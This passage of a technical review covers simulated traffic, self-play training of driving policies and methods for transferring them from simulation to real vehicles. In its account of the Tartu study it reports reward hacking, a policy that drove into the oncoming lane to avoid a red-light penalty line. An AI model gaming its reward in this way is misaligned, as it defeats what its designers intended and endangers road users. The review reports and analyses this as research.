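The challenge compares simulated traffic with the traffic recorded around a real car. It does not measure how sim agents would react if the car drove differently from the recording, although they are used because road users replayed from logs cannot react. It also ignores road users who arrive after the start and anything that happens after eight seconds. Chang and colleagues add that its measures suit vehicles and do not capture whether pedestrians keep to pavements and crossings.

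The metric can penalise sensible behaviour because it judges simulations only against the recording. Chang and colleagues describe a scene in which the recorded car turned into a car park, while the simulated car drove straight on, stayed on the road and received a low map score. In another scene, sensor noise made recorded vehicles appear to collide, so simulations without a collision lost points.

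In an example from Wang and colleagues, a recorded car slows down, probably for something the sensors missed, and then disappears from view. CAT-K copied the slowing, stopped the car in the middle of an empty road, and scored 0.6120. A corrected simulator kept the car moving and scored 0.5103.

Rare behaviour hardly affects the score. If a reckless driver appears in one recorded scene in a thousand, a model that scored zero on every such scene would lose less than 0.001 from its average. Thirty-two futures are also too few to show whether a model produces rare events at the right rate. A manoeuvre with a probability of one in a thousand would appear in only about 3% of such sets. A model can therefore match ordinary driving closely and still simulate drivers running red lights far too often, or never.

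### Traffic that crashes on its own

Learned sim agents crash too often. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) note in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* that the top two models in the 2024 challenge had collisions in 5–6% of scenarios and left the road in 6–12%, while people in the recordings rarely did either. If the software under test failed in one scene in a thousand and the simulated traffic caused a crash in one in twenty, engineers running 10,000 scenes would have to find about ten real failures among some 500 false ones.

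Reducing these crashes can lower the realism score. Wang and colleagues' correction uses a second network that rates each candidate movement by the situation it leads to, and makes badly rated movements less likely. Added to CAT-K, it cut the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8%, compared with 5.2% in the recordings. The overall challenge score fell from 0.7647 to 0.7189. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the metric's preference for copying the recording. Their example supports that, but one example cannot show how much of the drop it explains. (Their collision rates are higher than those from the 2024 challenge partly because they counted all moving road users.)

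### Reactive agents trained by reinforcement learning

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues used *self-play* instead of imitation, so copies of the policy being trained controlled all the vehicles in the scene. Each vehicle received a reward of 1 for reaching where its recorded counterpart ended up, and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training took a day on one graphics card. In 10,000 unseen scenes, an average of 99.81% of vehicles reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road.

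These averages overstate the agents' ability, because many vehicles start right beside their goals and need only stay put. Without those vehicles, the paper's figures are 99.4%, 0.5% and 0.6%. Because a scene can contain dozens of vehicles, about 9% of scenes still had at least one that crashed, left the road or missed its goal. The scenes had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. The agents did much worse on unusual tasks. When the researchers placed the goals behind the vehicles in 13 scenes, only 53.5% of vehicles reached them. Another 15 minutes of training on those scenes raised this to 100%, but that does not show that the agents could handle other unusual tasks.

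Nothing in this reward requires driving like a person. Discounting even encourages vehicles to rush, since a goal reached sooner is worth more. SPACeR, the method of Chang and colleagues, therefore ties self-play to a model of human driving. At each step a CAT-K model, which sees the whole scene, gives the probability that a human driver would make each of 200 short movements. The policy being trained sees only its surroundings. It earns a bonus for movements that CAT-K considers likely, and training also penalises the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

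D = Σ π(m) · log[π(m) / π_ref(m)]

The sum is over all movements *m*, where π is the policy and π_ref is CAT-K. If the two agree everywhere, *D* is zero. If the policy gives a swerve a probability of 0.9 and CAT-K gives it 0.01, the swerve adds about 4 to *D*. This penalty accounts for most of the gain in realism, and with it the agents no longer need a reward for reaching a goal.

SPACeR scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play, 0.720 for SMART and 0.766 for CAT-K. These scores cover only vehicles in a small sample of scenes, so they are not comparable with the leaderboard figures. SPACeR's agents crashed and left the road less often than those of SMART and CAT-K. They also needed much less computation. Their network had about 65,000 parameters, compared with 3.2 million for CAT-K, and simulated 212 scenes a second, compared with 22.5 for SMART.

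Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues later showed the conflict between realism and reliability especially clearly. They compared plain self-play, self-play anchored to a model trained on only 30 minutes of human driving, and a version of SMART trained on 52 days of it.

| Policy | Realism score | At-fault collisions with replayed traffic | Collisions among its own copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, 52 days of human driving | 0.755 | 1.6% | 6.1% |
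| Plain self-play | 0.680 | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.725 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

SMART scored highest on the challenge's realism measure, but its agents crashed into one another about 30 times as often as the anchored policy's agents. More human data did not further improve the anchored policy's realism.

### How the choice of traffic changes the result

A low crash rate doesn't make simulated agents good for testing, because agents that dodged every mistake a car made would make a reckless car look safe. Chang and colleagues tested 38 planners in replayed, CAT-K and SPACeR traffic. The planners' scores agreed less with log replay in SPACeR traffic than in CAT-K traffic, which Chang and colleagues take as a sign that SPACeR's agents react more realistically. But unrealistic reactions would also reduce agreement with log replay, and the experiment had no results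 from real roads to show which explanation is right.

Distelzweig and colleagues ran planners against several kinds of traffic in 1,000 scenes chosen for difficult interactions. Scores are out of 100, and a planner gets zero for any scene in which it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal.

| Planner under test | Intelligent Driver Model traffic | Self-play traffic | SMART traffic | Log replay |
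|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 24.0 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| Trained by self-play | 46.7 | 59.5 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| SMART, used as a planner | 27.7 | 33.3 | 36.2 | 37.7 |

The self-play planner got its best score among copies of itself, and SMART got its best score among the recorded drivers it had learned to imitate. The self-play planner led by 26 points in self-play traffic but by only one in log replay. A developer testing on the same 1,000 scenes could therefore conclude that it was far better or barely better than SMART, depending on how the other road users were simulated.

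One response is to test against several driving styles. Following Gigaflow, a large self-play system, Distelzweig and colleagues trained a single network that takes its reward weights as input, so changing the weights makes it drive aggressively, normally or cautiously. The rule-based planner scored 34.0 among aggressive drivers but only 16.5 among cautious ones, who blocked its way.

Such controls also need checking. Lu and colleagues built simulated agents with adjustable speed, acceleration, safety and road-keeping. An early version responded strongly to a request for slower driving, but by leaving 76% of the vehicles at a standstill. Under the same request, the final version kept 95% of the recorded speed, and its measured response was about a sixth as large.

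## Training driving policies in simulation

Developers also use reactive simulated traffic to train driving policies. A simpler method is *imitation learning*, in which they train a network on recordings of human driving to output what the driver did in each situation. This needs neither a simulator nor a reward, and most driving networks that work from camera images learn mainly this way. But careful drivers rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from it.

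### How copying errors add up

Suppose a policy steers slightly too far to the right on a bend. The car is now closer to the kerb than the human drivers ever were, so the network has to guess, and a bad guess takes the car further off course. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound on the damage. Let *p* be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert it copies, measured in the situations that the expert encounters. Let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps, the policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

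T² · p

The policy has *T* chances to make its first mistake, and after that it may do the wrong thing at every remaining step. With ten steps a second and one mistake in a thousand, the bound is 10 mistakes in 100 steps for ten seconds of driving, but 360 in 600 for a minute. In some problems, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps, so a better proof cannot remove the square.

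The remedy is to train the policy on the situations it gets itself into. The method of Ross and colleagues, called DAgger, works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and the policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The policy drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action she would have taken.
3. The developer adds these examples to the data and retrains the policy on all of it.
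4. After several rounds of steps 2 and 3, the developer keeps the version that performs best in validation.

If the policy now disagrees with the expert with probability *p* in the situations that the policy itself reaches, the extra cost is at most

u · T · p

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can return to normal driving within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. With *u* = 3, the bound for ten seconds falls from 10 to 0.3. If one mistake can put the car in a ditch, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before.

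On a public road, the second step of DAgger would mean letting a half-trained policy drift towards the kerb. In a simulator this is harmless, and another policy can serve as the expert.

### Why good plans can still produce bad driving

Open-loop tests miss these accumulating errors. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguished two reasons why planners with high open-loop scores drive badly in closed loop.

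One cause is that the simulator's images differ from the ones the planner was trained on. When the researchers changed only the images and kept the car on its recorded path, the planned paths became much worse. A network that translated the planner's internal features from one kind of image to the other reversed much of this decline.

The other cause is how the planners learned to score plans. Open-loop training scores a whole plan, several seconds long, as if nobody would react to it. In closed loop, a car carries out only the start of each plan before making a new one. To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues had planners choose among their own candidate plans using either their learned scores or the simulator's scoring rule. The difference in driving quality between the two methods grew once a run lasted longer than a single plan. Beyond that point, the correlation between open-loop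 and closed-loop scores also fell sharply. The researchers conclude that this mismatch in scoring is the main cause of the gap.

A comparison of two related planners shows that reinforcement learning does not improve closed-loop driving if its reward comes from open-loop scoring. DiffusionDriveV2 adds such training to DiffusionDrive and scores higher on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark. In eight-second closed-loop runs, it scored 29.8 out of 100, compared with 43.3 for DiffusionDrive and 91.1 for the human drivers. When the surrounding traffic reacted to the car, DiffusionDriveV2 scored 31.9 and DiffusionDrive scored 45.3.

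Zhao and colleagues raised DiffusionDriveV2's score to 61.5 by translating its features and choosing among its plans differently while it drove. That improvement should be discounted somewhat, because their method chooses plans by nearly the same measures that the test scores, and it assumes an accurate map and known speeds for the other cars. All the closed-loop runs also took place in a simulator, on scenes converted from recordings.

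### Self-play, step by step

In self-play, a policy trains entirely in closed loop. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest well-documented case, a simulator and training system called Gigaflow.

Gigaflow simulates moving shapes on a map and generates no images. It has eight maps with 136 km of lanes in total, which it randomly stretches, skews and mirrors. On each map it places up to 150 road users at random and gives each a destination, often with intermediate points to visit. Each road user receives the nearby lanes, road edges and signals, as well as its neighbours' positions and speeds, but not their destinations.

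A single network with six million parameters chooses the actions of every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Part of its input describes the body it is controlling. Because they all share this network, every road user's experience trains it, and the computer can calculate all their actions in one batch.

Road users are rewarded for reaching their destination and keeping to their lane, and penalized for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. The simulator randomly sets the weight of each term for each road user and includes the weights in that road user's own input. A driver with a tiny penalty for running red lights will often run them. The others cannot see this weight, so they must learn to handle a driver who may not stop.

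The learning algorithm is *proximal policy optimization*, or PPO. The current policy drives for a while in thousands of simulated worlds. A second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each situation. The *advantage* of an action, *A*, is how much better things turned out than the critic expected. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, but only by a limited amount. Let *r* be an action's new probability divided by its old one. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer*, who use the same algorithm, give the quantity to maximise as the average of

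min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A )

where "clip" keeps *r* between the two limits. They set *c* to 0.2. If an action had a probability of 10% and turned out well, the formula gives no further credit for raising that probability above 12%. The limit matters because the experience came from the old policy and is a poor guide to a very different one. After the update, the new policy drives and the cycle repeats.

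Most driving is uneventful, and the critic predicts its outcome almost perfectly, so most actions have an advantage close to zero. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discard up to 80% of the samples and train on the rest, where the choice of action affected the outcome.

They also tracked how the cars learned to merge, using a scene in which an obstruction forces several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million state transitions, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those already on the right got through. After 100 billion, all of them merged reliably.

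### What Gigaflow achieved

A full training run covers more than a trillion transitions, equivalent to 1.6 billion km or 9,500 years of driving. It takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and costs less than $8,000, based on the quoted cost of under $5 per million km.

The trained policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, equivalent to 17.5 years of continuous driving. The other road users were copies of the policy, and Distelzweig and colleagues found that a self-play planner does best in this kind of traffic. The figure therefore measures how reliably the policy drives among copies of itself, and it cannot be compared with a human crash rate.

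Tests on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, are more informative. Without further training, the same policy beat the best earlier planners on all three, even though most of those planners had been trained or designed for a single benchmark. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each one and blamed none on the policy. They attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as a road user appearing inside the car. In Waymax the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged that five were avoidable and the policy's fault. These are the judgments of the policy's developers, though they published videos of all the cases.

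Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, so the roads in the CARLA test were not wholly unfamiliar. In nuPlan and Waymax, the cars around the policy followed versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, although the paper's abstract describes the recorded scenes as taking place "amidst human drivers". All three tests ran in simulators, two of them on scenes from real recordings.

Self-play policies can diverge from how humans behave, which Chang and colleagues regard as one of the main obstacles to using them on real roads, because a policy that only maximises reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people. *SHRED* (2026) reports that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists move by the same equations as its cars. *SHRED* also trains all three together, but gives each type its own movement rules, rewards and goals.

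### A smaller attempt on a real city's map

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia want to put a self-play policy in a real car in their city. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, August 2026) reports their progress. They followed Gigaflow's approach with PufferDrive, an open simulator, but trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each training episode puts 32 road users into an area 200 metres square for 20 to 40 seconds, along with parked cars and pedestrians on fixed paths.

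The researchers trained two small networks, each for eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. The simpler one, Deep Sets, ran faster and gathered 630 years of driving experience, while the other, a transformer, gathered 57 years. Both had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow.

The policies then drove three sets of routes in CARLA. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of a route the car completes with a factor that shrinks with every infraction.

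| CARLA routes | Deep Sets, 630 years | Transformer, 57 years | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

The policies often took a wrong turn or got stuck, especially on tight bends. Sisask and colleagues suspect such bends were unfamiliar because their policies, unlike Gigaflow's, never trained on CARLA's maps. Infractions lowered the scores further. The transformer completed 84% of the distance on average on the Leaderboard routes, but infractions more than halved its score.

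The researchers watched 110 of the transformer's red-light violations. About 84% occurred because the policy followed the training simulator's definition of the offence, which differs from CARLA's. The training simulator penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red. CARLA penalises a car that is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red, even if it has already crossed the line.

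In the other 16%, the policy moved into the oncoming lane to drive round the penalised line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. This is *reward hacking*, because the policy avoided the penalty in a way its designers did not intend. On a real road, driving into the oncoming lane would be worse than crossing the line on red. Sisask and colleagues suggest also penalising any drive through the junction on red. They cannot explain why Gigaflow had so few violations when, as far as they know, it modelled traffic lights in much the same way.

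A driving policy may break a rule that its reward leaves out, such as stopping at stop signs. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop lines from give-way lines, so the researchers set no penalty for failing to stop. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24% it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14% it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

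More worryingly, the policy often got right of way wrong in tests on the Tartu map. In 63 scenes, two cars approached a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and one behind a stop line on a side road. They never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who gave way in only one scene. Copies of one policy can avoid each other by following their own convention, but a human driver on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait.

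The policies also treated pedestrians inconsistently. The transformer stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it usually passed behind them, but in 15% of cases it drove in front.

Some parts of the method worked as intended. In 128 scenes where the car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it failed only once to change lanes in time. The randomised rewards also produced varied drivers. Road users with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in far more than their share of crashes. Pairs of road users who both had weights this low made up 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions.

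In Waymax, the transformer collided in 2.20% of scenarios, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. The study does not isolate how much less training, a smaller network or a different map contributed to the difference. All tests took place in simulators, and the researchers still aim to put the policy in a real car. They say that collisions are still too frequent for real traffic and that the policies rely on perfect knowledge of nearby objects, which no real sensor provides.

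### Learning to drive from camera images

Gigaflow gives its road users information as a list, but a camera-based car has to work out the same information from images. Self-play needs billions of steps, and rendering a realistic image for every car at every step would be far too slow. Three projects from 2026 found different ways around this problem.

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) first trained a teacher by self-play, with lists of objects as its input, and then used DAgger to train a camera-based student. The student drove every car in a simulated scene, where its camera images were plain drawings with boxes for road users and strips for lanes. In each situation the student reached, the teacher took over in a copy of the simulation to show the path it would drive. Finally, the researchers used pairs of real photographs and matching drawings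 to adapt the part of the student's network that interprets images, leaving the part that plans unchanged.

They then tested the older theory directly by training versions of one student from the same teacher and running them in HUGSIM, the simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. A student that only copied the teacher scored 18.6 out of 100. Ordinary DAgger, in which the student drives one car, raised this to 30.1, and letting the student drive all the cars raised it to 33.2. Most of the gain came from training on situations the student itself had driven into, as Ross and colleagues would predict.

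A stronger version of the student scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same kind of network trained to copy human drivers. In the most extreme scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash, the self-play student scored 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the human-trained network. Rowe and colleagues found that the human-trained network tended to drive fast and outran its attackers, while the self-play student gave way and got stuck. Across all scenes, the self-play student collided at an average speed of 2.0 metres per second, compared with 5.3 for the human-trained network.

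On NAVSIM-v2, which uses recorded scenes and adds views from shifted positions, the self-play student scored 50.1 and the human-trained network scored 48.3. The human-trained network reached 54.7 when its training also included simulated examples of recovery, so methods other than self-play can also supply what recordings lack.

Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Applied Intuition, did not use the drawings. Their teacher drove 2.4 billion simulated kilometres in 96 hours on 16 graphics processors. They then froze its planning layers and trained an image network to supply the input to those layers. For this they used 1.83 million frames, about 51 hours of driving, each with both a camera image and a list of the objects in the scene. They trained the student to give each action the same probability as the teacher did, and to treat scenes as similar when the teacher did.

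The student scored 0.490 out of 1 on 88 HUGSIM scenarios, compared with 0.520 for the teacher and 0.452 for the best earlier camera-based planner. The comparison is less exact because this policy chooses one action at a time instead of a whole path, so the researchers had to redefine two parts of the score. These results also aren't comparable with those of Rowe and colleagues, since an older planner that both teams tested scored 0.360 in this study and the equivalent of 0.237 in theirs. The teacher learned from boxes, so the student has had no training in reading brake lights or hand signals.

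In both projects the teacher knows things that a camera cannot show. Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pictura*, object that the student then learns to copy decisions based on information it cannot see. The team, mostly from the car-parts maker Valeo, built a renderer fast enough to train a policy without a teacher. Their policy, Alberti, learned by self-play and PPO from four simulated cameras, each producing a simple drawing of 96 by 54 pixels. Training took 50 billion steps and covered about 35 million km.

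To test their objection, Yin and colleagues removed one road user at a time from a scene and measured how much the probability of braking changed. For Alberti, the change fell to zero as the removed road user became fully hidden, but a policy trained on lists still responded to people it could not have seen. At empty blind corners, the list-trained policy accelerated because its input showed that nobody was coming, while Alberti slowed down whether or not a car was there.

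In its own training world, Alberti drove somewhat worse than the comparison policies, which took lists of lanes and speeds as input. It ran red lights about six times as often as one of them, perhaps because a distant traffic light covers only a few pixels. On road layouts taken from Waymo's recordings, Alberti did better than the comparison policies. It reached 86% of its goals, compared with 72% for the policy with the fullest information, and had fewer collisions. Yin and colleagues think this is because the renderer draws real and invented roads in the same style, while the numbers in the lists differ more between the two.

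None of the three projects tested its driving policy in a real car. Rowe and colleagues used a reconstructed-scene simulator and recorded data, while Xiong and colleagues used only the reconstructed-scene simulator. Alberti has driven only in its own simulator and has never received a real camera image.

### Moving to a new city with only its map

A driving company that expands to a new city usually collects recordings of human driving there first. NOMAD, the method in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tries to replace those recordings with self-play on the city's map. The researchers trained a policy to copy human drivers in Boston, then trained it further through self-play on maps of Singapore, where people drive on the left. They supplied Singapore's speed limits and rough traffic density. The reward covered only reaching goals, colliding and leaving the road,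 as in Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues' self-play work. A penalty similar to the one Chang and colleagues used kept the policy close to the Boston one.

The original Boston policy reached its goal in 42% of the Singapore scenes. NOMAD's policies reached it in 87–94% and raised the realism score from 0.680 to between 0.757 and 0.770, depending on when training stopped. A policy trained to copy 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore reached its goal in only 55%, although that is little data for imitation.

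The results depended on both the map and starting from the human-trained policy. Self-play on Boston's roads helped much less in Singapore than self-play on Singapore's roads. Self-play in Singapore without the human-trained policy produced a policy that reached almost every goal but drove less like a person.

Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% of runs to 0.9%, and those that involved a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Maps explain the first gain because they show the shape of the roads, but they don't record local habits such as who lets whom go first. The main test could hardly have revealed problems with these habits, because the policy controlled every moving vehicle. The test ran in a simulator on maps and scenes from recorded driving, and the researchers do not claim that the policies are ready for real roads.

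## Methods for carrying a policy from simulation to the road

When a policy moves from the simulator to the road, its observations come from real sensors and its commands go to a real car, which may respond later or more weakly than the simulated one. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sim2Real-AD* that these two changes make each other worse. Unfamiliar observations lead to unreliable commands, which the car then carries out in an unfamiliar way.

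Researchers have tried to transfer driving policies from simulation to real vehicles since at least 1989, when Dean Pomerleau presented ALVINN, a neural network that learned lane following from artificial road images and then steered a real vehicle. *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (Müller, Koltun and colleagues, 2018) calls this work inspiring but limited to rudimentary lane following. In early transfers of deep networks to real cars, in 2018 and 2019, the cars drove at only 10 to 30 km/h.

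### Fitting the simulator to the car

In *system identification*, developers record how a real car responds to known commands, give the same commands to the simulated car, and adjust the simulator until the two motions match. Aljalbout and colleagues give a common measure of the mismatch over *T* time steps:

E = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖²

Here *s_sim* and *s_real* are the simulated and real states at the same step. The car's steering gain, *k*, is the number of metres the car moves sideways when commanded to move one metre. If the real car moves 0.95 metres, the developer sets *k* to 0.95 in the simulator.

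In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019) fitted two values to measurements of their test car before training a policy in CARLA: the largest steering angle and the delay before a steering command took effect.

System identification assumes that some setting of the simulator reproduces the car's behaviour and will remain accurate. But a tyre's grip varies with its temperature and pressure, the car's load and the road surface, so a gain measured on a dry road may be wrong in the rain. Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues consider it infeasible to model all these effects accurately (*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, 2025).

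If the simulator's equations omit an effect, no parameter value can reproduce it. Developers can then train a neural network on the differences between simulated and real motion and use its output to correct the simulated motion. But learned models of a car's motion usually fit only one vehicle and are hard to check across conditions.

### Domain randomization

Developers who cannot pin down *k* can train the policy to cope with a range of values. Domain randomization looks for the policy π that maximises

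E_ξ∼p [ J(π, ξ) ]

where ξ is a set of simulator parameters, *p* is the distribution from which the developer draws them, and J(π, ξ) is the policy's expected return in a simulator with those parameters. The simulator typically draws a new ξ for each training episode. The formula would also cover a software agent if ξ determined which of its tool calls fail.

Domain randomization goes back at least to 1997, when Nick Jakobi proposed completely randomizing the simulator features that had no basis in reality and slightly varying those that did, according to *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017). In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues applied the idea to camera images. They trained a network to locate objects on a table, using simulated scenes with random and deliberately unrealistic textures, lights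 and camera positions. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, without training on any real images of the task.

To see what randomization does to a policy, suppose that *k* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The policy must move the car one metre sideways with a single command of *c* metres, without knowing *k*. It misses by 1 − *kc* metres. If the reward is minus the square of the miss, the expected return is

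−E[(1 − kc)²] = −1 + 2c·E[k] − c²·E[k²]

This is highest when c = E[k] / E[k²]. For this range, E[k] is 1 and E[k²] is 1.0033, so the best command is 0.997 metres. The car then misses by at most about 10 centimetres.

A cautious developer might widen the range to between 0 and 2. The average gain is still 1, but E[k²] rises to 1.333 and the best command falls to 0.75 metres, because a large command can overshoot by a lot when the gain is high. On a real car with a gain of 1, this policy stops 25 centimetres short, while the earlier policy would have missed by 0.3 centimetres.

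A policy with memory can partly avoid this drawback. If it commands a move of one metre and the car moves 0.9, it can infer the gain and adjust its next command. Developers can also choose the range more carefully. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one method that starts with a narrow range and widens it as the policy succeeds, and another that estimates the range from real data.

Varying the gain does not prepare the policy for a factor that the simulator leaves out. Suppose the simulator has no delay, but the real car carries out each command one step late. If the policy corrects 0.997 of its remaining distance at every step and the gain is 1, the car's distances from the target are roughly 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and 1 metres, and it keeps weaving from side to side. The timid policy would weave too, but its swings would shrink by about 13% per step, so excess caution can accidentally help with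 a factor missing from the simulator.

When Tobin and colleagues left stray objects out of the training scenes, the average error in locating a real object among others rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. For an object alone on the table, it rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 centimetres. Leaving out random image noise made almost no difference in either case.

Osiński and colleagues tested randomization on a full-size car in more than 400 drives. The car drove nine routes, totalling about 2.5 km, at 15 to 30 km/h in real traffic with a safety driver. Their standard training varied the weather, the graphics quality and the camera images. A model trained with much less variation learned faster in simulation but performed worst of the ten models on the road.

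Randomizing the car's behaviour worked less well. Two models trained with random steering responses, delays, target speeds and measurement errors drove poorly, and the one with memory did slightly worse than the one without. The researchers had no explanation, and did not test one possibility, that the random ranges were too wide. Among models that drove decently, they also found that scores in simulation predicted performance on the road poorly.

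### Giving the policy a simpler view

*Abstraction* keeps many differences between the simulator and the road away from the policy. In Müller and colleagues' system, a perception network trained on real street photographs marks each pixel as road or not road. The policy receives only this map and outputs two points to drive through, 5 and 20 metres ahead. A conventional controller turns the points into steering and throttle commands. The policy's input therefore contains no textures or lighting, and the policy does not have to account for how strongly the steering responds.

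The policy trained on the perception network's flawed road maps, rather than the perfect ones CARLA could have supplied, so that it would learn to cope with the errors it would meet outside the simulator. After training on 28 hours of simulated driving, the policy drove a one-fifth-scale truck on clear, wet and snowy roads on two continents without further training.

Abstraction depends on the simplified view containing everything the task requires. A map of road and not-road, for example, cannot show whether a traffic light is red. Abstraction also depends on the perception network working about as well on the real road as it did during training.

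Huang and colleagues faced a harder mismatch, because their policy had learned from CARLA's perfect overhead maps and their real van had only a front camera. They labeled the camera image with an existing network and used geometry to project the road surface onto an overhead map. Another component converted the policy's outputs into physical commands that did not depend on the vehicle. They then continued training the policy in simulation, adapting it to the new commands and the new maps one after the other. After about 30 minutes of calibration, the policy drove a full-size Ford E-Transit through car-following, obstacle-avoidance and stop-sign scenarios. They present this as a proof of concept.

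### A transfer to two full-size vehicles

In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) transferred a policy from simulation to two vehicles at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. Their simulator creates random maps of roads, grass and obstacles rather than camera images, and the policy's input is the 60-by-60-metre square of map around the vehicle. They trained the policy with PPO for a billion steps, which took about 68 hours on one graphics processor. On the real vehicles, a perception network builds the same kind of map from camera and lidar data.

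The policy drives a virtual vehicle, which moves according to the simulator's simple equations, and a separate controller makes the real vehicle follow it. The policy therefore always controls a vehicle that responds like the one it trained on. Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues tested this arrangement in 2025 on a closed, paved route of 1.9 km at up to about 40 km/h. The real car deviated sideways from the virtual path by 2.9 centimetres on average and 18.5 centimetres at most. The virtual car waited whenever the real one fell too far behind.

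The 2026 test used a 3 km track with hairpin bends, construction barriers, poles and tall grass. Each vehicle was meant to drive three laps. They covered 17.3 km in total without human intervention, at speeds of up to 33.6 km/h. The second vehicle did not finish its last lap. In rain and fading light, its perception network overestimated the size of the obstacles, so it stopped at a gap it had driven through on the previous lap.

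The transfer failed without the virtual vehicle. When the researchers sent the policy's commands directly to the second vehicle, it missed the first curve, headed towards an obstacle and stopped in front of it.

The two vehicles weighed 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes, and the policy had trained with only the lighter one's wheelbase. On a simpler track, their speeds at the same points differed by an average of 0.32 metres per second. When both received identical maps instead of building their own, the difference fell to 0.15 metres per second, so about half of the original difference came from perception.

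The simulator had no moving road users, so the result covers only driving around fixed obstacles. The researchers leave moving road users to future work. The method could also fail in a skid, because the virtual vehicle cannot slide and a skidding car could not follow it.

### Translating between simulated and real images

Abstraction requires someone to decide what the policy can ignore, whereas in *image translation* a network learns from examples how simulated and real scenes correspond. For *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018), Bewley, Rigley and colleagues collected about 60,000 simulated images with a simulated expert's steering commands, and about 58,000 real images without commands. The real images were not matched to simulated images of the same scenes.

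One network converted simulated images into an internal code, and another did the same for real images. Two more networks turned the code back into either type of image. Training imposed three main requirements:

- An image translated into the other type and back should match the original.
- Translated images should be hard to tell from genuine ones.
- The code should be enough to predict the expert's steering.

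On the road, the policy steered using an encoding of the real camera image. The researchers compared this method with simpler ones on a private 250-metre road, at 10 km/h and without other traffic.

| Method | Average distance per human intervention |
|---|---|
| Always driving straight | 23 m |
| Simulator-trained network, unchanged | 9 m |
| Translating real images for a simulator-trained network | 10 m |
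| Training on simulated images translated to look real | 28 m |
| Aligning internal features without translating images | 15 m |
| Learning translation and steering together | No intervention in 3 km |

The unchanged network did worse than driving straight. Learning translation and steering together helped because the steering task made the translator preserve what mattered for driving. When the researchers removed that influence, the average steering error on real recordings rose by about half.

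Choosing between the methods by open-loop tests would have led to the wrong choice. On real recordings, the network trained on translated images had a smaller average steering error than the joint method, but when driving it needed help every 28 metres. Always driving straight had the smallest error, because most recorded driving was nearly straight.

Translation fails when it changes the meaning of a scene. The joint method also drove on side streets in Cambridge, where it generally worked if the translation was correct, but the human driver had to take over when the translator turned a car into a footpath. Huang and colleagues add that such methods need substantial real data and retraining for each new vehicle.

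### Training on real and simulated data together

A developer who already has real recordings can use simulation to add situations they lack. Joint training assumes that the real examples will keep the policy's driving realistic and stop it from relying on rendering flaws. *SimScale*, which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, tests this with about 100,000 recorded scenes. It produces new ones as follows:

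1. It reconstructs the recorded scene with Gaussian splatting and discards poor reconstructions.
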